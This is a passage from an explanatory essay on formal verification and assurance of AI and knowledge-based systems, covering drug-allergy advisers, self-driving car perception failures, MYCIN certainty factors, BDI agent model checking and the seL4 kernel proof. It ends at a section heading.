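Some rules remain incomplete whatever language they are written in. For example, the rule that a drug is safe for a patient who is not allergic to it needs exceptions for pregnancy, kidney disease, other medicines the patient takes, and tablets that spoiled in a hot delivery van, and it is easy to think of more.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* is the rule that one can cross a river in a rowboat. The rule works only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of others. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to a listener who suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, the listener proposes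 a helicopter, and then objects to the intended solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

McCarthy's remedy is to write the rule with a single open exception, so that the boat can cross unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. He calls this circumscription. If someone adds the fact that the boat leaks, and leaks prevent crossing, the program withdraws its conclusion. The assumption is harmless in a puzzle because, by convention, nothing exists there beyond what the text and common sense imply. At a real river, it is what McCarthy calls "a rule of conjecture", and it is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

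A proof can therefore show that a drug is safe given the listed exceptions, but not that the list is complete. Evidence that it is complete comes from people searching systematically for hazards and from restricting where the system operates. An advisory system for a clinic that treats only adults and stocks forty drugs needs far fewer exceptions than one for a general hospital. Such limits make the real situation more like McCarthy's puzzle, although a small clinic can still receive spoiled tablets.

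### Getting the right symbols in and the right actions out

A mapping failure can occur even when the language has the right term. Ann tells a nurse about her allergy, and the nurse types "PCN", a common abbreviation for penicillin, into a notes field. The note is true, and the language can express it as allergic(Ann, penicillin), but no part of the program makes that translation. When the doctor enters amoxicillin, the engine finds no allergy and the adviser reports the drug as safe.

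Clinical records contain many errors of this kind. *Multi-label classification of symptom terms from free-text bilingual adverse drug reaction reports* notes that staff often type drug reactions as free text even when the system offers a list, so pharmacists or allergists have to code the entries by hand before automatic alerts can use them. *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records* examined a system holding the records of 96,708 patients. Staff entered 473 reactions, 2.2% of all drug reactions, as reactions to "sulfur" drugs, a label that does not identify any one class of medicine. For 15 patients, they described a reaction in the field for "allergy status unknown".

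Data standards prevent some of these failures by fixing what each symbol stands for. The hospital group in *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* matches what a doctor types against a coded list of medications, classes and ingredients, and has restricted free-text entries. But a standard helps only those who share it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, found several coding systems in use for drug allergies, so an entry may need to be translated again when a patient changes hospital. The review also found that few systems used language processing to read free text, because it was difficult. A current language model could probably interpret "PCN", but the mapping would then depend on a learned model, which would also need assurance.

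The same kind of error can occur with numbers. Suppose the adviser also checks each dose against a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. The doctor types 5000, meaning milligrams, but the program reads the number as micrograms. It therefore compares 5 milligrams with the limit and accepts a dose five times the maximum.

Proofs can check a lot at this layer. If the programmer gives milligrams and micrograms different types, a compiler can reject any comparison that doesn't convert between them. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it. These tools can find illegal type conversions and calculate the range of values a variable might take. A developer could use one to show that the entry form never accepts a dose below 50 milligrams, which would stop the false reading of 5 milligrams.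 But the tool cannot determine which unit the doctor meant, and a range check misses any error that stays within the range, such as 250 typed for 500.

A proof relates symbols only to other symbols, so evidence that a program's symbols match the world has to come from comparing them with the things they represent. Testers can enter prescriptions whose contents they already know and check the resulting symbols. Technicians calibrate an instrument by measuring something of known size, such as a one-kilogram weight on the clinic's scales. A detector that reports its confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the objects it labels with 90% confidence are labelled correctly. All this evidence can go out of date, because scales drift and clinics change their forms.

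If the mapping between sensor readings and the world fails, a program can respond exactly as specified and still crash an aircraft. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the aircraft's two fatal crashes as an egregious case in which the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

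On the output side, the adviser's "safe" means only that the engine found no recorded allergy to the drug's class. A doctor may take it to mean that the drug is suitable, although the program has not checked the dose or the patient's kidney function. The message "no recorded allergy to this class" would describe the result more accurately. The clinic would still have to watch doctors use it to find out whether they understand it correctly.

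### Why learned perception resists assurance

Unlike the adviser, a self-driving car has to produce its own symbols. A neural network turns the pixels from a camera into a symbol such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", and an explicit reasoner applies a rule that the car must brake for pedestrians in its path. A proof about the reasoner can show that it acts correctly on the symbols it receives, but not that those symbols describe the road accurately.

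Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why they think nobody can yet assure the mapping between a system's symbols and the world. They divide a self-driving car's picture of the world into a local model, which records what is around the car now, and a domain model, which describes how such things move. Engineers can write the domain model themselves and use it to check the car's planned actions. But the check compares the plan with the local model, so if the perception network misses a pedestrian, the check can't detect that the plan would hit them.

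Conventional assurance depends on understanding how a component works in all circumstances. Nobody has that understanding of a large network, whose weights come from training, so most of the evidence has to come from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of fatal failures in aircraft and cars at around one in a billion. Showing a rate that low would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, by the 3/n estimate used earlier for drug reactions.

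Researchers have put much effort into robustness, which means that small changes in an image should not change its label. Without it, a small sticker can make an image classifier misread a traffic sign. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that methods that guarantee robustness have worked only for fairly simple systems, and not for a self-driving car's object detector. They also regard robustness as the wrong target. A robust network can still be inaccurate, for example if it consistently fails to detect pedestrians in fog.

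Combining sensors can introduce errors. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the lidar, a laser sensor, labelled her "other", then "vehicle", then alternated between the two, and later switched to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. The car used a crude priority scheme to combine its sensors, and because the label kept changing, the tracking software never determined her path, even though at least one sensor detected her throughout. Developers now use better methods of combining sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody knows how to assure those either.

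### Measured failures and proposed remedies

Recent measurements show that perception can be far from one failure in a billion. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied detectors that miss people without warning. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, their detector found 64.3% of the people. They then added a monitor that rejects images on which the detector is predicted to fail. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, so it still missed about one in six.

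The result also depends heavily on which images the testers choose. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a way to concentrate testing on risky scenes, such as those with crowds or partly hidden pedestrians. In the hardest scenes selected this way, the detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians. That figure is a poor guide to performance in ordinary driving, but an average over easy images could have hidden the weakness.

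IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that reflective clothing, which makes people more visible to drivers, may hide them from cars' automatic braking systems. Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing, IIHS says* reports that three 2023 models were driven at 25 miles per hour towards a crossing dummy, whose clothing and lighting were varied, and two of the three hit it on most runs. The systems are still worth having, since earlier IIHS research found that they reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. They are also improving, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in American Automobile Association tests, the share of night-time collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Even then, high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some tests and made the pedestrian undetectable in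 others.

Bloomfield and Rushby first suggest avoiding the need for learned perception where possible. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, and a shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise cyclists. Where a car must share the road, they would keep a conventionally engineered emergency system as the last defence and try to make perception good enough that the emergency system rarely has to act.

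Combining several systems with different designs and training data can improve that perception. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million cases. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that there is no feasible way to show such independence, because some scenes are hard for every system. If the second system fails in one tenth of the cases that defeat the first, the joint failure rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby accept diversity as grounds for only modest confidence.

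They also favour having the local model predict what the sensors should detect next, with the system correcting the model when the prediction fails. If a vehicle that the car has been tracking suddenly disappears, the system can keep the vehicle in its model, infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it, add the truck and slow down. Large prediction errors would give a continuous warning that the model may be wrong. But small errors do not prove that the model is accurate, because a network that consistently misreads a scene could still predict its own misreadings.

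Bloomfield and Rushby's last proposal is to divide driving into narrow situations, called micro-ODDs (an ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions a system is designed for). Each would have its own simple emergency system, such as radar and braking for dense traffic. The car would then need assured perception only to recognise which situation it was in, which may be easier. They present this as a direction for research and call assured perception "a neglected topic".

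### Can anyone specify the mapping?

To verify a perception system, engineers need a specification of what it should do. Requiring the network to output "pedestrian" exactly when a pedestrian is present leaves "pedestrian" undefined. Defining a pedestrian as a person on foot leaves "person" and "on foot" to be defined in turn. Philosophers call this the symbol-grounding problem. Definitions connect symbols to other symbols, so something else must connect them to the world. In practice, human labellers make this connection by marking pedestrians in thousands of images. Because their labels are examples rather than a definition, they may not settle whether a woman walking a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

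The difficulty is smaller for physical quantities. Engineers can measure the distance to the car in front independently of the network, so they can state how accurate the network's estimate must be. They can also derive the required accuracy from the safety required of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a learned component that detects signs. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least k of n successive attempts, and the paper derives the detection rate the network needs from the tolerable risk of missing a sign.

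Suppose the system requires three detections in five attempts and the network succeeds 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability of missing the sign is 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or about 0.9%. If fog makes all five attempts fail whenever one fails, the probability is 10%. Although the specification is precise, whether the network meets it depends on the weather.

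Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a more general form of specification, called a perception contract. Let x be the true state of a car, including its distance from the vehicle ahead and from the centre of the lane, and let e be conditions such as fog. The network's estimate is h(x, e), the controller g turns an estimate into steering and braking, and f gives the car's next state. R is a set of safe states in which a suitable control can always keep the car. The contract M assigns to each true state a set of acceptable estimates and must satisfy two conditions:

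- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in the chosen range of conditions.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

If conformance and correctness both hold and the car starts in R, it stays in R. Conformance ensures that its first estimate is acceptable, correctness then ensures that its next state is in R, and the same argument applies at every later step. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and a mathematical description of the car. They have to test conformance on data, since it involves the network and the weather.

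Miao and colleagues used a related method to correct perception errors as the car drives. A second network uses each estimate of the car's state to infer a set of states the car might really be in, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested this in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, combining three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately extreme. When the controller was given the true state, the car was safe in all 54. With learned perception, it crashed or left its lane in 45, all in extreme weather. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average time to finish by only 2.8%.

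A theorem guarantees that the method is safe if the inferred set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, and in the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the set sometimes omitted it. The simulator supplied the true state for these checks. On a real road, engineers would need other instruments to measure it, and they would have to calibrate those instruments too.

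## Inference from the knowledge to conclusions

A statement follows from a knowledge base if it is true in every possible situation in which the whole knowledge base is true. Logicians write this as KB ⊨ a, where KB is the knowledge base and a is the statement. They write KB ⊢ a if the engine's reasoning method can derive a from KB. Ideally the two always agree, which takes two properties:

- Soundness: if KB ⊢ a, then KB ⊨ a.
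- Completeness: if KB ⊨ a, then KB ⊢ a.

Completeness here is a property of the reasoning method. A method can be complete while the knowledge base has many facts missing.

A sound method never derives false conclusions from true knowledge, but it can miss true ones, and even a method that derives nothing is sound. Suppose the clinic stocks a tablet that combines antibiotics from two classes, and the adviser's method checks only the first class listed for each drug. Every warning it gives is correct, but a patient who is allergic to the second class gets no warning, and the doctor sees "safe". Completeness would prevent this failure, so it matters at least as much as soundness for a program meant to raise an alarm.

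Complete inference can be too slow in a language as expressive as FL, so developers often settle for a sound method that sometimes stops without an answer. The program then needs a third response, "don't know", for those cases.

### Chaining and the order of rules

In Ann's case the engine used backward chaining, which starts from the query. A forward-chaining engine would start from the stored facts and add unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann) to them. For rules as simple as the adviser's, forward chaining is sound and complete. It also always finishes, because a finite number of drugs and patients allows only a finite number of facts.

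Backward chaining is also sound, but a simple version can get stuck on circular rules, such as the earlier pair about risk and monitoring. When asked whether a drug is risky, the engine goes back and forth between the two rules forever and may never try a third rule that would have answered the question.

Many expert-system engines repeatedly find every rule whose conditions hold, select one by some priority, such as the order in which the developer wrote the rules, and carry it out. The order of selection doesn't affect the final result if rules only add facts and the engine keeps going until nothing new appears. It does matter if using one rule prevents the use of another.

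Two of the earlier dosage rules show this. One gives adults the full dose, and the other gives patients with impaired kidneys half the dose. An engine that stops at the first matching rule gives an adult with impaired kidneys the full dose if the age rule comes first and half the dose if the kidney rule does. Read as plain statements, the rules imply both doses in either order. The developer has used the order of the rules to express that kidney disease overrides age, which a pharmacist proofreading them could easily miss. Adding a condition to the age rule that excludes patients with impaired kidneys removes the dependence on order.

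### When no recorded allergy means no allergy

Sam is allergic to penicillin, but he registered at the clinic this morning and nobody has asked him about allergies yet. When his doctor enters amoxicillin, the engine looks for allergic(Sam, penicillin), finds nothing, and the adviser reports the drug as safe.

Every line of the knowledge base is true, and the engine searched all of it. The mistake was to conclude that the drug is safe because the engine could not derive that it is unsafe. The knowledge base is consistent with Sam having the allergy and with his not having it, so it implies neither that the drug is safe nor that it is unsafe. Treating a statement as false after failing to derive it is called negation as failure. Programmers like it because otherwise they would have to record every class of drug that each patient tolerates.

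Negation as failure is sound under the closed-world assumption, which is that any relevant fact missing from the knowledge base is false. For the adviser, this reasoning needs three conditions:

1. The knowledge base lists every class the drug belongs to and every allergy the patient has.
2. "Unsafe" means only that the patient is allergic to one of the drug's classes.
3. The reasoning method is complete and finishes its search.

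Suppose a drug is unsafe for a patient. Then the drug belongs to a class the patient is allergic to (condition 2), the knowledge base contains both facts (condition 1), and the engine derives "unsafe" (condition 3). So if the engine finishes without deriving "unsafe", the drug is not unsafe. The argument is valid, but condition 1 is a claim about drugs and patients. The evidence for it has to come from the pharmacist and the nurse, and it belongs to the accuracy layer, not the inference layer.

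The same assumption appears in robots. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated robot that searches a grid for earthquake survivors. The robot concludes that the area is empty if it believes every square on its list is empty. If the list omitted a square, the robot could declare the area empty without checking that square.

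Negation as failure also makes missing knowledge more dangerous. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so an incomplete knowledge base only yields fewer conclusions. With negation as failure, adding allergic(Sam, penicillin) changes "safe" to "unsafe", so leaving it out makes the program wrongly conclude "safe". The clinic could reduce this danger by having a nurse enter reviewed(Sam) after taking a full allergy history. The adviser would answer "safe" only for reviewed patients and "allergies not known" for everyone else. A nurse could still miss an allergy, but the program would no longer treat patients as having no allergies when nobody had asked them.

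### MYCIN's certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules were too uncertain for a plain yes or no. Each had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a hypothesis. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper first presented in 1985, explains how the engine combined the factors x and y of two pieces of evidence for the same hypothesis:

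- If both are positive, the result is x + y − xy.
- If both are negative, the result is x + y + xy.
- If they have opposite signs, the result is (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)).

In Heckerman's example, a liking for parties supports, with a factor of 0.8, the hypothesis that someone is an extrovert, and a liking for solo backpacking counts against it with a factor of −0.5. The two factors combine to give 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If being an extrovert supports doing social work with a factor of 0.4, the engine multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24 for social work.

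Whether 0.24 follows from the rules depends on what the numbers mean. Shortliffe and Buchanan, who created the factors, defined them in terms of probabilities. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and p′ the probability after it. The factor is (p′ − p)/(1 − p) if the evidence raises the probability, and (p′ − p)/p if it lowers it. So a factor of 0.7 removes 70% of the doubt, 1 − p, and a factor of −0.5 halves p.

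Heckerman shows that under this definition the answer depends on the order of the evidence, using an example that starts with a probability of 0.4 and applies factors of 0.7 and −0.5.

| Order of evidence | Probability after the first piece | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| −0.5, then 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

MYCIN's combination formula gives 0.4 in either order, which by the definition means a probability of 0.64. The same evidence therefore supports three different probabilities, so the formula can't be computing the quantity as defined.

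Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties its creators wanted, such as that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Infinitely many probabilistic interpretations have these properties. In all of them, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the hypothesis, and one of them has a combination formula that gives results close to MYCIN's. But these interpretations work only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Fever and sweating are not conditionally independent, because feverish patients sweat more whatever infection they have, so an engine that counts both in full will become too confident.

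Shortliffe and Buchanan defended certainty factors by pointing out that MYCIN performed as well as experts. That is good evidence about cases like the ones they tested, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone adds rules whose evidence overlaps. A proof of soundness would have covered those additions.

### The Fensel framework

In the 1990s, Dieter Fensel, Arno Schönegge, Rix Groenboom and Bob Wielinga developed a way to split the proof of a whole knowledge-based system into smaller proofs. Fensel and Groenboom (1999), in *A software architecture for knowledge-based systems*, describe its four parts:

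- The task definition states the problem the system should solve.
- The problem-solving method is the reasoning procedure. Its description includes its competence, meaning what its results are like, and the knowledge it requires.
- The domain model contains the knowledge itself, the properties that developers can prove from it, and the assumptions they have to take on trust.
- The adapter connects the other three. It translates between their vocabularies and adds whatever requirements and assumptions they need to fit together.

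Fensel and Groenboom's example is a system that supports anaesthetists by diagnosing the causes of abnormal measurements. The task is to find a set of causes that is complete, meaning that it explains all the observations, and parsimonious, meaning that no smaller set within it does. This is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. They therefore use a more modest method, the set-minimiser, which starts with a set of causes that explains everything and removes one cause at a time as long as the remaining causes still explain everything.

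The set-minimiser guarantees less than the task requires. No single cause can be removed from its result, but removing two together might still leave a valid explanation. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has risen by 20 points. Causes A and C each raise it by 20 and B lowers it by 20, so all three together explain the rise. Without A or without C the net change is zero, and without B it is 40, so the method stops with all three, even though A alone would explain the rise.

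The adapter closes this gap with a condition called monotonicity, under which adding causes never takes away an observation already explained. Formally, H ⊆ H′ implies expl(H) ⊆ expl(H′), where expl(H) is what a set of causes H explains. Suppose the method returns a set S, and a proper subset T of S also explains everything. Let x be a cause that is in S but not in T. S without x still contains T, so by monotonicity it also explains everything, and the method would have removed x. Therefore no such T exists, and S is parsimonious.

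In the anaesthesia model, monotonicity follows from the stored knowledge, because no cause in the model cancels a symptom. Other conditions don't follow from the model. The most important is "complete fault knowledge", the closed-world assumption that the patient has no disease that the model leaves out. Fensel and Groenboom call this assumption critical for relating the system's output to the actual patient.

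Each part and each connection has its own proof obligation:

| Part or connection | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|
| Task definition | The task is consistent, so a solution is possible |
| Problem-solving method | The procedure finishes and has the stated competence |
| Domain model | The knowledge divides into consistent parts and, given its assumptions, has the stated properties |
| Adapter to task and method | The adapter's requirements cover all the knowledge that the task and the method need |
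| Method to task | The method's competence, with the adapter's additions, achieves the task's goal |
| Domain model to adapter | The model's properties and assumptions satisfy the adapter's requirements |

The main practical advantage is that a developer has to prove the competence of the set-minimiser only once, and can then reuse it for engines or electrical circuits by proving the obligations about the new domain and the connections.

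The framework also places the adviser's closed-world assumption in the adapter. The task requires that the adviser never report a drug as safe for a patient allergic to its class, but the method guarantees only that it reports "safe" when it can't derive "unsafe". The adapter therefore has to add that the allergy records are complete. The clinic can treat completeness as a requirement and have nurses review every record, or treat it as an assumption and let doctors use the adviser only for patients whose records are complete. Fensel and Groenboom describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that a requirement demands more knowledge while an assumption reduces the range of cases the system can handle.

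### A failed proof in KIV

The four researchers tried out these obligations with KIV, an interactive theorem prover in which a person guides the proof and the program checks each step. The task was to choose the best hypothesis from a set by hill-climbing, which starts with one candidate and keeps moving to the best neighbouring candidate until no neighbour is better.

They proved that hill-climbing finishes, because the number of candidates better than the current one falls with every move. They also proved that it ends at a local optimum, a candidate with no better neighbour. Although the method is simple, attempting the proofs exposed several errors in their specification. The original stopping rule could let the search run forever, and they had forgotten to require a non-empty set of candidates.

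The researchers next had to connect this result to the task, which was to find the best candidate overall. One adapter introduced the assumption that every candidate is a neighbour of every other, and the proof was easy. Another introduced the weaker assumption that every candidate except the best has a better neighbour. The researchers expected this to be enough, but the proof ended with a goal they could not prove. They found that the better neighbour might not belong to the set they had given the method, so hill-climbing could stop too early. They had to add the assumption that it did belong.

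This is a strong argument for such proofs, since a review could easily have missed the hidden assumption, which might then have surfaced only when the system failed. However, the examples are small, and the anaesthesia model is a simplified part of a larger one and leaves out time. The proofs also cover only a specification of the reasoning, so a program that implements it needs its own proof.

### Correct choices given the agent's beliefs

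A satellite or robot constantly receives new facts from its sensors, and its developers can't check them in advance. Dennis and colleagues therefore ask whether the system chooses correctly given what it believes. They study BDI agents, which are programs organised around beliefs (stored statements, which may be false), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals the agent is currently pursuing).

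An ordinary safety property is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad is ever the case. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case. They check such properties with a model checker, AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program and explores every state the program can reach. Whenever the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of the inputs selected for the test, including combinations that make no physical sense.

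One case is a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. It has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines, and the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The property to be checked was that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster. With failures possible in all three thrusters, AJPF explored 16,609 states in 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds and confirmed the property. A similar check with no thruster failures explored 33 states in ten seconds.

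Model checking also revealed faults in the satellite's software, which the developers had already tested in simulation and on physical equipment. The agent had no plan for some situations. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired broke again. The developers added plans for both.

The proof does not establish that the agent's beliefs are true. If a faulty sensor leads the agent to believe that the satellite is in position, the property still holds while the satellite drifts away. To conclude that the satellite is in position, engineers must add the premise that the agent believes this only when it is true. The evidence for that premise belongs to the mapping layer. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues write out all such premises. They prove that the robot eventually finds the survivor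 if its sensors are correct, its motors work and the survivor stays still. If the survivor can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square.

The method also has practical limits. The researchers wanted a stronger result about thruster failure, but had to restrict it to the x thruster because the conditions for all three made the check too large. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) reports that AJPF cannot check timing and needs too many resources to verify a whole platoon, so it uses AJPF for each vehicle's decisions and a second model checker, Uppaal, for timing. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that he aims to keep the verified agent as small as possible because proof methods do not scale well.

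Recent designs follow this advice. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check a BDI agent that serves as a robot's safety function, separate from the software that does the robot's main work. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that AJPF can check whether the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location".

### Checking each answer with a certificate

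Proving that a large engine is sound and complete can be very hard, especially if its developers have added many shortcuts to make it fast. Another approach is to check each answer. The engine produces a certificate with each answer, and the certificate records the reasoning in enough detail for a small, separate program to check it.

The certificate for "amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann" consists of the rule, the values substituted into it, and the two facts. The checker confirms that the rule and facts are in the knowledge base and that they give this conclusion. It doesn't have to search for anything, so its code can be short. If the checker is correct, any answer it accepts follows from the knowledge base, even if the engine has bugs.

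A certificate for "safe" takes more work, because it has to show that no derivation of "unsafe" exists. For doxycycline, the engine can supply a set of facts, S. The checker confirms that S contains every fact in the knowledge base, that applying the rules to S gives nothing outside it, and that unsafe(doxycycline, Ann) is not in S. Every derivation starts from facts in S and no step leads out of it, so "unsafe" cannot be derived. The checker would reject a certificate from the engine that looks at only one class of a combined tablet, because that engine's S would omit a warning that the rules can still produce from S. Sam's case would pass, however, because the checker compares S with the knowledge base, and Sam's allergy is missing from it.

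Trust now depends entirely on the checker, so researchers try to prove it correct. Many use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) brings into Lean the family of rule languages that the adviser's rule belongs to, and cites earlier work on using Lean to verify reasoning in these languages. *The Chase in Lean* (2026) provides a library of proved results about the chase, a form of forward chaining for rules that can also state that something exists without naming it. Its developers suggest that the library could support a verified reasoner, which would need no certificates because the proof would cover all its answers in advance.

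Certificates can also support reasoning with probabilities. Suppose Tom's doctor knows only that he is allergic to amoxicillin, ibuprofen or both. Each allergy may be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Three fit what the doctor knows, and two of those three include an amoxicillin allergy. If all four were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Tom is allergic to amoxicillin is 2/3. Counting the combinations that satisfy a logical formula is called model counting, and adding weights handles combinations that are not equally likely. Unlike a certainty factor, the resulting probability has an exact meaning, and a certified count guarantees the arithmetic. The weights are knowledge about the world, so they need separate evidence.

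Counts over hundreds of variables can't be checked by hand. *count-catcher* (2026) turns certificates for model counts into Lean theorems. It compares its checker with two older ones, one with a correctness proof and one written in C without a proof, on the output of the same counting program. In one group of tests, the older verified checker reported the right count every time, while the unverified one reported a wrong count in seven cases, so a checker without a proof can introduce errors of its own. The proof need not make checking slow. Excluding Lean's startup time, *count-catcher* typically took about a quarter as long as the older verified checker.

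## Implementation and proofs about the program

A program can have a bug even if the reasoning method it implements is sound and complete. Maya has twelve allergies, one of them to penicillin. The adviser stores a patient's allergies in pages of ten and uses a counter, i, for the number of pages after the first. It then uses i to go through its rules, which are numbered from 0, but the programmer forgot to reset i to 0 first. For a patient with ten allergies or fewer, i is already 0, so the program tries every rule. For Maya, i is 1, so the program skips rule 0, the adviser's only rule. It derives nothing and reports amoxicillin as safe.

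Tests could easily miss this bug. If one patient in 500 has more than ten allergies, a tester who picks 200 patients at random has a 67% chance of picking none of them. Even a test on Maya's record passes if she tolerates the drug, because "safe" is then the correct answer. A test suite could therefore run every line of the program without revealing the bug.

### What a proof of a program contains

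A proof can cover every patient at once. It needs a formal specification, which for the adviser is the one given earlier, and a formal semantics for the programming language, which describes mathematically what each statement does to the computer's memory. For example, the statement i = i + 1 adds one to i and leaves everything else in memory unchanged. The semantics must also define what happens if i is already the largest number that fits.

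The proof connects the program to the specification by refinement, which means that every behaviour of the program is one the specification allows. Developers usually prove this one step at a time. They define a relation R between the program's states, s, and the specification's states, σ. For the adviser, R might hold when the pages in memory contain exactly the allergies in the specification's set. After showing that R holds at the start, they prove the following for every step:

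- If R(s, σ) holds and the program can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

It follows by induction that the program never does anything the specification rules out.

To prove a loop correct, the developer needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. The adviser's loop can use "no rule with a number below i gives 'unsafe'". When the loop ends, i equals the number of rules, so no rule gives "unsafe" and the answer "safe" is correct. The developer also has to prove the invariant for the first round, which is trivial if i is 0 because no rule has a number below 0. In the faulty program i may start at 1, so the developer would have to prove that rule 0 never gives "unsafe" for a patient like Maya. That is false, so the proof cannot be completed, and the unproved goal points to the missing reset.

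Once the programmer has fixed the bug, the proof holds for patients with any number of allergies that the program accepts. It also holds for any knowledge base, even one full of false statements, so a pharmacist can add a drug without anyone redoing the proof.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this kind is about a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. A bug there can undermine every other program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof, written with the interactive theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, for a very small kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (code written directly in the processor's own instructions).

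The proof uses two specifications of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification contains the data structures and algorithms, and the team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The proof has two stages. One shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the other shows that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

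| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof from executable to abstract specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof from C code to executable specification | 55,000 lines | Under 3 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | Not separately reported | 9 person-years |

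The whole proof, including libraries and generated parts, is about 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, now that the tools exist.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and porting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had systematically tested the C code. Most of the defects were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one part of the code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened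 a security hole.

The proof also has to be updated when the code changes. When the team added a system call that combined existing ones, adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. Adding a new kind of access permission changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

Verification takes less work when developers write the program with the proof in mind. Kathleen Fisher, who managed a US defence research programme on high-assurance vehicles, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that verifying existing code is much harder. The invariants that make it work often exist only in the programmer's head, and someone has to rediscover them.

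A refinement proof also makes later proofs cheaper. Integrity is the property that no program running on the kernel can change data without authorisation. The seL4 team proved integrity for the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. Klein told MIRI that proving integrity this way was 20 times less expensive than the original code verification.

Some properties do not carry over as easily from a specification to its implementation. If a specification allows a program to return either 0 or 1, a program that returns one bit of a user's password satisfies the specification but leaks that bit. Proving confidentiality therefore requires more than proving ordinary refinement.

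### What the proof assumes, and CompCert

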